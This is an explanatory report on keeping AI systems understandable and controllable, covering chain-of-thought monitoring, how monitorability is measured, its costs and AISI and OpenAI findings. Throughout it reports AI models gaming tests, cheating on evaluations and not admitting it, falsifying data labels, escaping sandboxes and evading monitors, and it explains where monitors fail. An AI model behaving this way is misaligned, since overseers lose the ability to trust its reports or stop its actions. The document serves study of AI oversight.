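# Keeping AI systems understandable and steerable: the measures available, what they cost and where they fall short

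## What does it take to understand and guide an AI system, and why might that ability shrink?

Oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means learning enough about what the system is doing, or is disposed to do, to correct or stop it. Developers, governments and outside researchers read the text in which a model works through a problem, study its internal calculations, and try to build models whose workings are easier to follow. They also require companies to disclose what they know, collect reports of incidents, release new models in steps, and have people review what the models produce. Much of this works because of features of today's systems that later systems may not have.

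On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government. The institute believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

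### Models, training and agents

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. A model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Engineers don't choose these numbers individually. Instead, a training program compares the model's output with a target, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this over enormous quantities of text. When someone uses the model, the input passes through many layers of arithmetic, and each layer produces a new set of numbers, called activations, which make up the model's internal activity. In most current systems, the weights stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations change with every word. An engineer can print out all of these numbers and still not know why the model gave a particular answer, because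 nothing labels what each number means.

Developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a checking program or a second model scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the task is to repair some software and the score is the share of tests that pass. A real repair gets the top score, but so does a trick that makes the tests pass without fixing the fault, and training strengthens whichever the model finds. Researchers call this kind of trick reward hacking. Christiano (2026), who helped invent the form of reinforcement learning that uses people's ratings as the score, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. He also argues that penalties for cheating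 sometimes make the cheating more skilful.

An agent is a model with tools attached, such as a web browser or a terminal for running code. The model picks an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. This cycle can last for hours. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that, between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for acting directly (editing files, running code, moving money) rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

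Before it answers or acts, a reasoning model writes out step-by-step text called its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so it shapes this text indirectly, by making reasoning that precedes high-scoring answers more common. This training doesn't ensure that the text accurately describes how the model reached its answer. But on hard problems the text is informative because the model often needs the written steps to reach the answer, much as most people need paper for long division. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere argue that developers can search the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They add that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the ability to do it may be easily lost.

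### Understanding is one ability and guiding another

Understanding a system means being able to predict what it will do and explain what it has done. Guiding it means being able to correct, restrict or stop it. If an agent that pays a firm's suppliers pays the wrong company on Friday, an auditor who reads the complete log on Monday can explain why, but the money is already gone. The clerk who had to approve the payment could have stopped it but saw only a name and an amount.

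Both parts of the example have counterparts in practice. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI analyzed the public disclosures of three AI companies. OpenAI runs a monitoring model over about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the review arrives about 30 minutes after the session. Anthropic also reviews sessions after they end, and its staff review roughly thirty summaries a week. A warning can therefore come after an engineer has merged the agent's code into the company's software. The researchers also found no public record of a named person or team with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model, although someone inside each company may well have that power.

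*Signals in the Noise* (2026) illustrates the clerk's position with reports on AI-assisted targeting in war. Officers approved the system's outputs after as little as twenty seconds, which they spent mainly confirming a demographic characteristic. They did not examine how the system had classified the person, so they had almost no basis for using their full authority to refuse.

Guidance for organisations increasingly treats understanding an AI system and guiding it as separate matters. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists interruptibility, legibility and human oversight as separate principles in its section on agents. The template in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) has separate headings for an organisation to describe its overseers' competence and their authority.

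The gain can be large when people can both understand an AI system and guide it. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI escaped their sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since added layers of monitoring. Activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for a given property, run first. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and people respond to alerts. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the company replayed the July records through the new system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI ran that test itself, on an incident it already knew about, which is easier than catching a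 new one. A case from September is better evidence because the monitors caught it live. A model in training reached the open internet through a network fault, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### Who needs to understand

The developer can see the most, including weights, activations, reasoning text and logs, and needs an answer within minutes if a training run goes wrong. Regulators have more time to judge whether a danger is serious enough to act on and whether a company is keeping its commitments, but they often get information late. Inc. Russia, a business outlet citing the AISI letter, reports that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Much of the evidence in the letter also came from the developers' own estimates, so outside researchers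 with no stake in the results need to be able to check it.

Users need something narrower, such as a reason to distrust a particular output. The organisations that deploy AI for them may be unable to provide it. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a report by the US standards agency NIST, which found that model providers, deployers and makers of third-party applications have unequal information, and that nobody has a validated method for monitoring systems in live use. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses AI agents to check new clients. Even if the bank were willing to pay for complete records, it could not assemble them, because the records are spread across several firms that do not share them.

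ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* outlines Burnham's proposed international guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, governments and the public should hear about the risks, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. A measure can help one of these groups without helping another. For example, an activation probe inside a company's training cluster is of no direct use to a hospital.

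### The case that oversight will weaken

*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that AISI published in May 2026, is the most systematic attempt to explain how these abilities might shrink. They interviewed 25 experts from government, academia, non-governmental organisations and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They define oversight as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties, whether through audits before release, monitoring during use or investigations after an incident. This definition covers understanding a system but not guiding it, so people could have full oversight of a model they cannot stop.

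The report examines five sources of oversight signal. The simplest is behaviour, meaning what a model does. Monitoring behaviour alone gives a minimum of protection where a harmful act is obvious, but audits based on it become less useful once a model can recognise a test and adjust. According to the report, this already threatens some audits. The report considers chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out, the most informative source at present, but under heavy pressure. This source disappears if developers adopt latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in its internal numbers without writing out the steps.

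The third source is the model's internal activations and circuits (groups of connected calculations that together do an identifiable job). Developers have started to use simple probes in products, but the more ambitious methods remain experimental. The fourth is memory. Today's systems store notes and pass messages in text, which investigators can read. Later systems may store memories as lists of numbers, or keep changing their weights between sessions, so that the model in use differs slightly from the one an auditor approved. The fifth is honesty training, which rewards a model for admitting what it has done. Researchers don't yet know whether models continue to do this outside the training environment.

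Across these sources, the authors count more than twenty pathways by which oversight could degrade, and they rate each for likelihood and severity. Likelihood is the chance that a pathway reaches its stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research and development. The authors use an existing probability scale, on which "likely" means a 55–75% chance. Severity is the damage to one channel of oversight if the pathway arises. It runs from low to extremely high, and the top grade means that the channel would be substantially compromised with no clear fallback. The authors therefore judge that a pathway rated "likely" and "high" has a better than even chance of badly damaging its channel. The ratings do not estimate the probability that oversight as a whole fails, and they do not cover systems far beyond human ability.

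Three recommendations follow. Developers should track, report and forecast changes in the properties that oversight depends on. This matters most for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case that relies on readable reasoning no longer holds once the reasoning stops being readable, and without measurement nobody would notice. Developers should also preserve oversight by design, keeping reasoning and memory in text where possible and leaving the most informative signals out of training, since a model penalised in training for what its reasoning reveals may learn to reveal less. Finally, they should invest in newer techniques as fallbacks. The executive summary puts another recommendation first, which is to run a varied set of existing tools, because these could probably have prevented some past failures.

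The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace text at all, and about how far models will come to use concepts that people do not have. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains why some of the other disagreements matter. If watching actions and blocking the suspicious ones is enough to prevent harm, developers need less proof beforehand that the model itself is trustworthy. If honeypots (staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave) are poor evidence of real conduct, current tests should carry less weight in a decision to release. Training a model to support oversight is worth much less if the effect stays in the training environment.

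The report bases all of this on judgement and literature. It measures no decline over time, and readers can't check its probabilities against a track record. Evidence from AISI's own testing came only in December, when *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the relevant properties were weakening, some faster than expected. The earlier report also doesn't claim that oversight has already failed. According to AISI's summary, existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. Taylor, the lead author, writes in a personal note that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, and that the hard cases are those in which the model is unaware of its own flaw, such as a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour.

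Oversight could also shrink while all of these signals remain intact, because there is too much to read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives grounds for more optimism, since agents leave logs and written reasoning that human researchers do not, and a company can watch them continuously in a way that no workforce would accept. But these records help only if a person or a reliable program examines them.

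### Four kinds of cost

Keeping a system understandable has a price, and it comes in four forms.

Keeping a model's reasoning useful to monitors may mean giving up some performance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) gives the example of process supervision, which scores the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its answer. The method may improve a model, and even make it safer, but it can make the reasoning less reliable for monitors. A developer who wants to avoid this may have to forgo the method, and the brief leaves open whether that would be the right choice.

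To keep a model easy to monitor, developers can often either spend more money and staff time or accept weaker performance. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model reasoning at greater length could match a larger one reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, though it used more computing power overall. With a fixed computing budget, the same choice would mean a weaker model. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a finding by Anthropic that monitoring a model's output for violations with real-time classifiers can add over 20% to the cost of running the model. People must then review the alerts, many of which are false.

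Disclosure meant to reassure outsiders can also expose secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspections provided assurance but also made espionage possible, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the category that required inspections. Some verification proposals reduce this risk. Under Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, outside evaluators would confirm how much computation a company's models can do without producing readable text. They would interview employees and offer a channel for whistleblowers, and would not need to see the models' designs.

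Finally, tests and audits take time, and a company with rivals may be reluctant to wait. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit finishes, but none that would withdraw the approval. Updating monitoring rules also takes time. A new model behaves differently from its first day in use, but the rules still fit the old one until someone updates them.

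Most measures carry more than one of these costs. The table gives the one likely to weigh most.

| Measure | Whom it mainly informs | Main kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning (keeping and monitoring the chain of thought) | Developers; outside evaluators with access | Lost performance |
| Interpretability (explaining behaviour from a model's internal workings) | Developers; outside researchers with access to the weights | Money and staff time |
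| Models designed to be understood | Developers and outside researchers; possibly users | Lost performance |
| Disclosure laws | Regulators, outside researchers and the public | Exposed secrets |
| Incident reports and reports on internal use | Regulators; other developers where the reports circulate | Exposed secrets |
| Staged deployment (access in steps, each conditional on the last) | Developers and selected testers | Delay |
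| Human review of outputs and alerts | Developers and deploying organisations | Money and staff time |

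## How do researchers measure whether a model is becoming harder to follow?

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model, and acknowledged that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that its models behave well outside training, but it gave no figure for the limit. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Unless someone can measure monitorability, nobody can tell whether a later model has broken a promise or a law to preserve it. A developer who suspects that a change in training made a model harder to follow also needs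 a score from before the change, measured in the same way as the later one.

The obvious thing to measure is faithfulness, meaning whether the chain of thought accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. Nobody can measure this directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal calculations as a line of reasoning, as Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues note in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Indirect tests are possible but hard to interpret. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and counted how often a model that used the hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Zaman and Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some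 models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

Researchers have therefore turned to testing monitors on facts they already know about what a model did. They check whether the monitor can work out those facts from the evidence it sees.

### Testing monitors on questions with known answers

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations across 24 environments. One model, the agent, performs a task. A second model, the monitor, reads some or all of the record and answers a question about it. The testers then compare the monitor's answer with the correct one. They establish the correct answers in three ways.

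In an intervention evaluation, testers change one thing in the agent's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and observe whether its answers shift. The monitor must then find signs in the agent's reasoning that the hint influenced it. This is harder than detecting that something happened, because the monitor has to identify why the behaviour changed.

A process evaluation uses a task with few valid routes to the solution, such as a maths problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Experts list the routes in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.

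In an outcome-property evaluation, a monitor uses an agent's reasoning or actions to predict a feature of the result that testers can verify separately. In a coding task, for example, testers may be able to establish whether the agent cheated to get a passing score.

A good monitor flags the runs that have the property in question and leaves the others alone. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the property that it flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of runs without the property that it clears. OpenAI combines the two in a score called g-mean². The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so its square is the product itself:

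g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Suppose an agent attempts 100 coding tasks and cheats on 10 of them. Four monitors would score as follows.

| Monitor | Cheating runs flagged (TPR) | Honest runs cleared (TNR) | g-mean² | Share of all runs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 8 of 10 (0.8) | 81 of 90 (0.9) | 0.72 | 89% |
| Never raises an alarm | 0 of 10 (0) | 90 of 90 (1) | 0 | 90% |
| Always raises an alarm | 10 of 10 (1) | 0 of 90 (0) | 0 | 10% |
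| Tosses a coin | 5 of 10 (0.5) | 45 of 90 (0.5) | 0.25 | 50% |

The silent monitor scores slightly higher than the careful one on ordinary accuracy, because cheating is rare. It scores zero on the product. A coin toss scores 0.25 on the product, so a score near 0.25 isn't evidence that a monitor has learned anything.

Interventions need more care than this example implies, because a hint may change the answer in only some runs, and a single run can't show whether the hint made the difference. Chance variation can also hide a small effect. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the suite's datasets, the scoring code and a filter that makes the estimates less sensitive to this noise. For Astra, OpenAI also left out intervention results in which fewer than 10% of instances showed a detectable effect.

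In the first results, from December 2025, OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. But in a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the monitor could learn very little from the reasoning.

Scores rose as models reasoned for longer. OpenAI could also raise them by asking the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint. Much of the benefit came from the new reasoning the agent wrote before replying, and the replies alone helped less.

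Researchers had reason to fear that reinforcement learning would make a model's reasoning harder to follow. Length limits encourage terse reasoning, and a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low scores. In two of its large training runs, OpenAI saw little change overall and some improvement in the early steps. Two runs are limited evidence, though, and the company did not rule out harm at a much larger scale.

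OpenAI studied the effect of size by training a family of models, varying the computing power used in initial training about a hundredfold, then giving them all reinforcement learning on the same tasks. A larger model performs more calculation for each piece of text it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. The results broadly fit this expectation, which helps to explain the advantage of small models that reason at length. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the result for one of the middle sizes was far from the trend.

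### Legibility and coverage

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a measure that developers could run cheaply on reasoning they already had. Their method, published in October 2025, gives a general-purpose language model fixed instructions for scoring each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on two scales.

The legibility scale measures whether the person who posed the question could follow the reasoning without outside help, in the language of the question. The coverage scale measures whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. A text can score well on either scale and badly on the other. For example, a complete proof written in cipher would get a perfect score for coverage but a low one for legibility. Models lose no marks on either scale for trying a wrong approach before finding the right one.

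The rater scores only correct answers to hard questions. On an easy question, the model may not need the written steps, and the text can be a justification added afterwards. Wrong answers often come from a confused model, whose muddled text would reflect its ability more than its openness.

To check the rater, the researchers took a clear and complete solution to a chemistry problem and gradually made it worse. They replaced explanations with flowery language and eventually random characters, or removed more and more of the derivation. The rater's scores ended up matching the ones they expected, but the match is weaker evidence because they had adjusted the rater's instructions using the same cases. They then ran a larger check on reasoning from difficult benchmarks. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language lowered legibility from near 100% to between 0 and 50%, depending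 on the damage. Deleting steps lowered coverage but often left legibility high.

The researchers then evaluated five models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.8% for legibility and 99.4% for coverage. Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its trained parameters), had the lowest scores, 97.3% and 95.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also served as the rater, so the researchers repeated the evaluation with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the rater and got similar results. That agreement doesn't rule out a bias shared by models from one developer.

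Because scores are already this close to the maximum, the method is more useful for detecting a decline than for ranking models. If a model stopped writing down its steps, its score would fall, because an empty chain of thought before a correct answer gets zero for coverage. But a fluent, complete argument that played no part in producing the answer would get the maximum score. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend using the scores alongside tests against models that try to evade monitors.

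### Control over the written reasoning

Both of those approaches can show how a model reasons when nobody interferes. Controllability is a model's ability to change its written reasoning on request. The CoT-Control benchmark measures this with more than 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply with the instruction.

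Unlike on most benchmarks, a high score here is unwelcome, because a model that can keep chosen words out of its reasoning might also be able to keep out the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI introduced the benchmark, it warned that this could lead developers to overestimate how safe a system is. The score doesn't measure whether a model is inclined to use this ability.

The first scores were low. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports a range of 0.1% to 15.4% for 13 models from several developers, with DeepSeek R1 scoring lowest. GPT-6 Astra's results, published six months later, were far higher. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of reasoning of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking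 in 1.7%. The increase held across three sets of questions and eight types of instruction.

OpenAI's examples show the difference. In one, the models had to solve a physics problem while alternating upper- and lowercase letters throughout. GPT-5.5 Thinking used much of its text to discuss the odd request and then didn't follow it, whereas Astra complied from the first word. In another, the models had to answer a history question while thinking about something else. Astra described sunlight on a desk and still answered correctly. But the question mainly tests recall, so this doesn't show that Astra could work through a long problem under the same restriction.

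OpenAI has not yet explained the jump. It is fairly confident that its training did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and quite confident that changes in Astra's architecture are not responsible. Astra's controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, a pattern OpenAI had not seen with earlier models.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports an OpenAI team's work on controllability and on what models can do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase controllability. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some changes to architecture have the same effect. The team calls both quantities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become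 harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. This work makes the reassuring 2025 result on reinforcement learning a poor guide to later training runs, though it doesn't strictly contradict that result, which concerned monitorability itself.

### What OpenAI measured in Astra

OpenAI also ran its monitorability suite on Astra, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Averaged across the evaluations, Astra's chain of thought was less revealing than Sol's at most lengths, but the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Most of the difference was because Astra wrote less. It produced more empty or nearly empty chains of thought, and short ones often left out or softened the evidence a monitor needed.

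Comparing chains of equal length shows how informative a given amount of text is, but it understates the practical change because Astra writes less than Sol at the same reasoning effort. When OpenAI ran both models at medium effort, Astra scored lower in almost every environment.

In tests involving destructive actions and patients' opinions about their own health, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length, so length does not fully explain the difficulty. The testers' change to the environment shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them plausibly on grounds that seemed unrelated to the change. A monitor would find little evidence of the change's influence in such text, and a rater assessing legibility and coverage would probably approve of it.

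Astra's actions, by contrast, gave monitors more useful evidence than Sol's did. Part of this improvement was real, because in some tests Astra's final answers more often included what had influenced them. OpenAI attributes other parts to quirks of the evaluations, including mistakes the monitor made about Sol. A monitor with access to everything, which is what OpenAI uses in practice, still did worse on Astra at most of the lengths tested. When OpenAI told the models to evade monitoring, Astra succeeded more often than Sol, mainly on tasks that needed little written reasoning.

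Astra improved over the same period on measures of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, and Sol in 36 of 100. OpenAI relied on results like these when it decided it could release a less monitorable model.

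That reasoning is defensible, since a model that misbehaves less often gives monitors less to catch. But the two sets of results are not fully independent, because a monitor may flag a model less often when it reveals less, even if it behaves no better. Apollo also cautioned that its low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model often wrote that it might be in a test and Apollo had only three days. OpenAI did at least publish the unfavourable scores. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the company's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such results.

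### AISI's trends report

OpenAI was measuring its own models with its own tests. The December 2026 trends report by Taylor and colleagues is an outside check that covers several developers. Its results come from the institute's testing of models before release, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figures below come from 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report.

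AISI first tested how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working, measuring difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model AISI had tested earlier. This is probably the most consequential result in the report, because the case for reading chains of thought depends on the idea that models have to write out their working to solve hard problems. It also means that the questions used in Emmons and colleagues' method must keep getting harder if the written steps are to remain necessary.

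The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, which is consistent with OpenAI's controllability scores. But they still struggled to keep the content out when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

In another experiment, AISI tested monitors that see only actions by telling models to try to escape a simulated sandbox. In the version with the weakest protections, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. The newest model in the study, code-named DERWENT, reached 32%, and AISI has not disclosed who developed it.

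The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to take part. If those are counted, about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. The result doesn't conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra's actions had become easier to read, because OpenAI compared Astra with Sol, and the 45% is for Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model.

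Finally, AISI examined how models respond to being watched. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In earlier tests by OpenAI, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned a monitor was present.

Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, making it the second developer to report such a decline in its own products. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against behaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. It saw no sign that the trends would reverse on their own.

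### Tests and ordinary use

Many of the most striking numbers come from tests that instruct a model to shape its reasoning or get past a monitor. These tests show what the model can do when asked, but not how often it does so unasked, and AISI gives no figures for how common this is in ordinary use.

Models can leave misbehaviour out of their reasoning even when nobody has instructed them to hide it. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes an earlier AISI study in which five leading models each attempted 475 runs of cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated without being told to. They often wrote nothing about the cheating in their reasoning, and when asked about it, they both named it and said it was wrong less than half the time. AISI did not conclude that the models were trying to deceive anyone, and the more capable models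 did not cheat more.

Models' ability to recognise a test affects these scores as well as audits of behaviour. In a November study reported by Exame, OpenAI counted how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers can correct for suspicion that appears in the text, but as models write less, they may leave some of it out. A falling count could then mean either that the tests have become more realistic or that the models are writing down less of their suspicion.

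Measurement also gets harder as models behave better, because researchers need examples of misbehaviour to calculate a monitor's true positive rate. OpenAI treats an outcome-property result as unreliable if it is based on fewer than three positive cases, which is a low threshold. It can instead test monitors on neutral questions, such as which theorem a model used, but nobody knows how well those results predict a monitor's performance on real misbehaviour.

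Every score also depends on the monitor. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI usually finds the opposite, that reasoning helps a monitor. Its system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. A persuasive rationale might have swayed the monitor, or two models from the same family might share blind spots, as AISI suggests. Trying monitors from other developers would help separate these explanations, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

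## What does it cost to keep a model reasoning in readable text?

A chain of thought is most useful to a monitor when the model could not have solved the problem without writing it. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which can need written reasoning because information moves through their layers in one direction. For each token, a transformer runs a fixed number of layers in order, and each layer can use what the layers below it computed for that token and earlier ones. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token, which the model then reads as input.

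If each layer counts as one step, a model with 60 layers can take 60 steps in a row before it has to write something. It can do many calculations in parallel within a layer, but that doesn't help when each step needs the result of the one before. If a problem takes 500 such steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and continue from them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and others, describes this text as the model's working memory.

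The argument shows that some of the reasoning must appear as text, but not that people can understand it. In principle, a model could use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and his co-authors think current models mostly don't, because they learned language from human writing before anyone trained them to reason.

On easier tasks, a model may write out its thinking simply from habit. This habit has been useful because models that cheat or follow malicious instructions on a web page often say so in their reasoning, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". But the habit can disappear if training favours shorter text or the model learns that someone is reading. And if a model could have done the harmful part silently, harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that it did nothing wrong. According to the position paper, it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far depends on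 models needing to write out their reasoning and how much on habit.

A model's written reasoning may not reveal harmful actions that take little thought, even when the model has to write to complete its main task. An agent may need pages of reasoning to repair a program but none to delete a log file along the way, so the pages can look harmless. OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-6 Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that take little reasoning. That is reassuring only while such tasks are minor, and AISI's tests suggest that the range of tasks Astra can do without writing out its reasoning has grown quickly.

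### Threats and industry norms

The position paper names four developments that could make chains of thought less useful. The first is more reinforcement learning. Early training teaches a model to imitate human text, but reinforcement learning rewards any wording that leads to right answers, so with enough of it the wording may drift away from readable English. The second is direct supervision, in which developers score the reasoning itself for being short, valid, polite or in a certain style. Third, training aimed at the final answer can indirectly change the reasoning too. Fourth, developers may adopt new architectures that let a model reason at length without writing.

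The authors asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions about training and release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version of the model. A developer that chose an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought could record the decision in the system card. The authors also allow for trade-offs, such as using a training method that greatly improves a model's behaviour but slightly reduces monitorability.

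In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, turned much of this into four recommended norms:

- Develop monitorability evaluations and publish the results.
- All else equal, prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".
- All else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning, until interpretability offers similar insight.
- Treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

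As an example of the last norm, a developer might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The norms don't specify how large a gain would justify such a change, and "all else equal" rarely describes a decision about a new product. The norms work better as a list of things a developer should have to explain than as limits on what it may build.

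### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, if the grader that scores a model's work is shown only the answer and the actions, the model gets no direct reward for making its reasoning look better than it is. Pachocki (2026) says in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI has tried to grade this way since its first reasoning models. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that rewarding reasoning for looking good can teach a model to hide misbehaviour rather than stop misbehaving.

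The rule also affects what customers see. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, because it expected that showing the text would eventually create pressure to supervise it. A company whose customers can read a model's crude or legally awkward thoughts has a strong motive to train the model not to write them. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI also wanted to stop rivals from training their own models on the text, but says that monitorability mattered more. Outsiders can't easily check this, since either motive would have led OpenAI to hide the reasoning.

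Following the rule means giving up process supervision, which could help with tasks whose final answers are hard to judge, and penalties for long reasoning, which would save computing power. Developers may also have to withhold the reasoning from everyone else to keep it reliable for their own monitors. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing raw reasoning for this reason, and the position paper takes no side. When the reasoning is withheld, users lose a chance to spot errors and report them.

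A developer can follow the rule and still influence the reasoning through training. The same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to sound agreeable can change the reasoning too. Human raters who have seen the reasoning may also score the answer differently because of it. Even using the chain of thought to find and fix tasks that allow cheating carries a risk. If developers repeatedly remove the cheats that monitors catch, those that persist across training runs will be the ones the monitors missed.

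Pachocki adds that agents' reasoning increasingly mixes with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, and it becomes harder to say where the private reasoning ends. He lists this among several reasons why OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

### A smaller model that reasons for longer

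OpenAI has made the most direct estimate of the monitorability tax. It took the family of models it had trained to study the effect of scale, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared models that performed equally well. From this comparison, it found that a smaller model reasoning at length can replace a larger one reasoning briefly.

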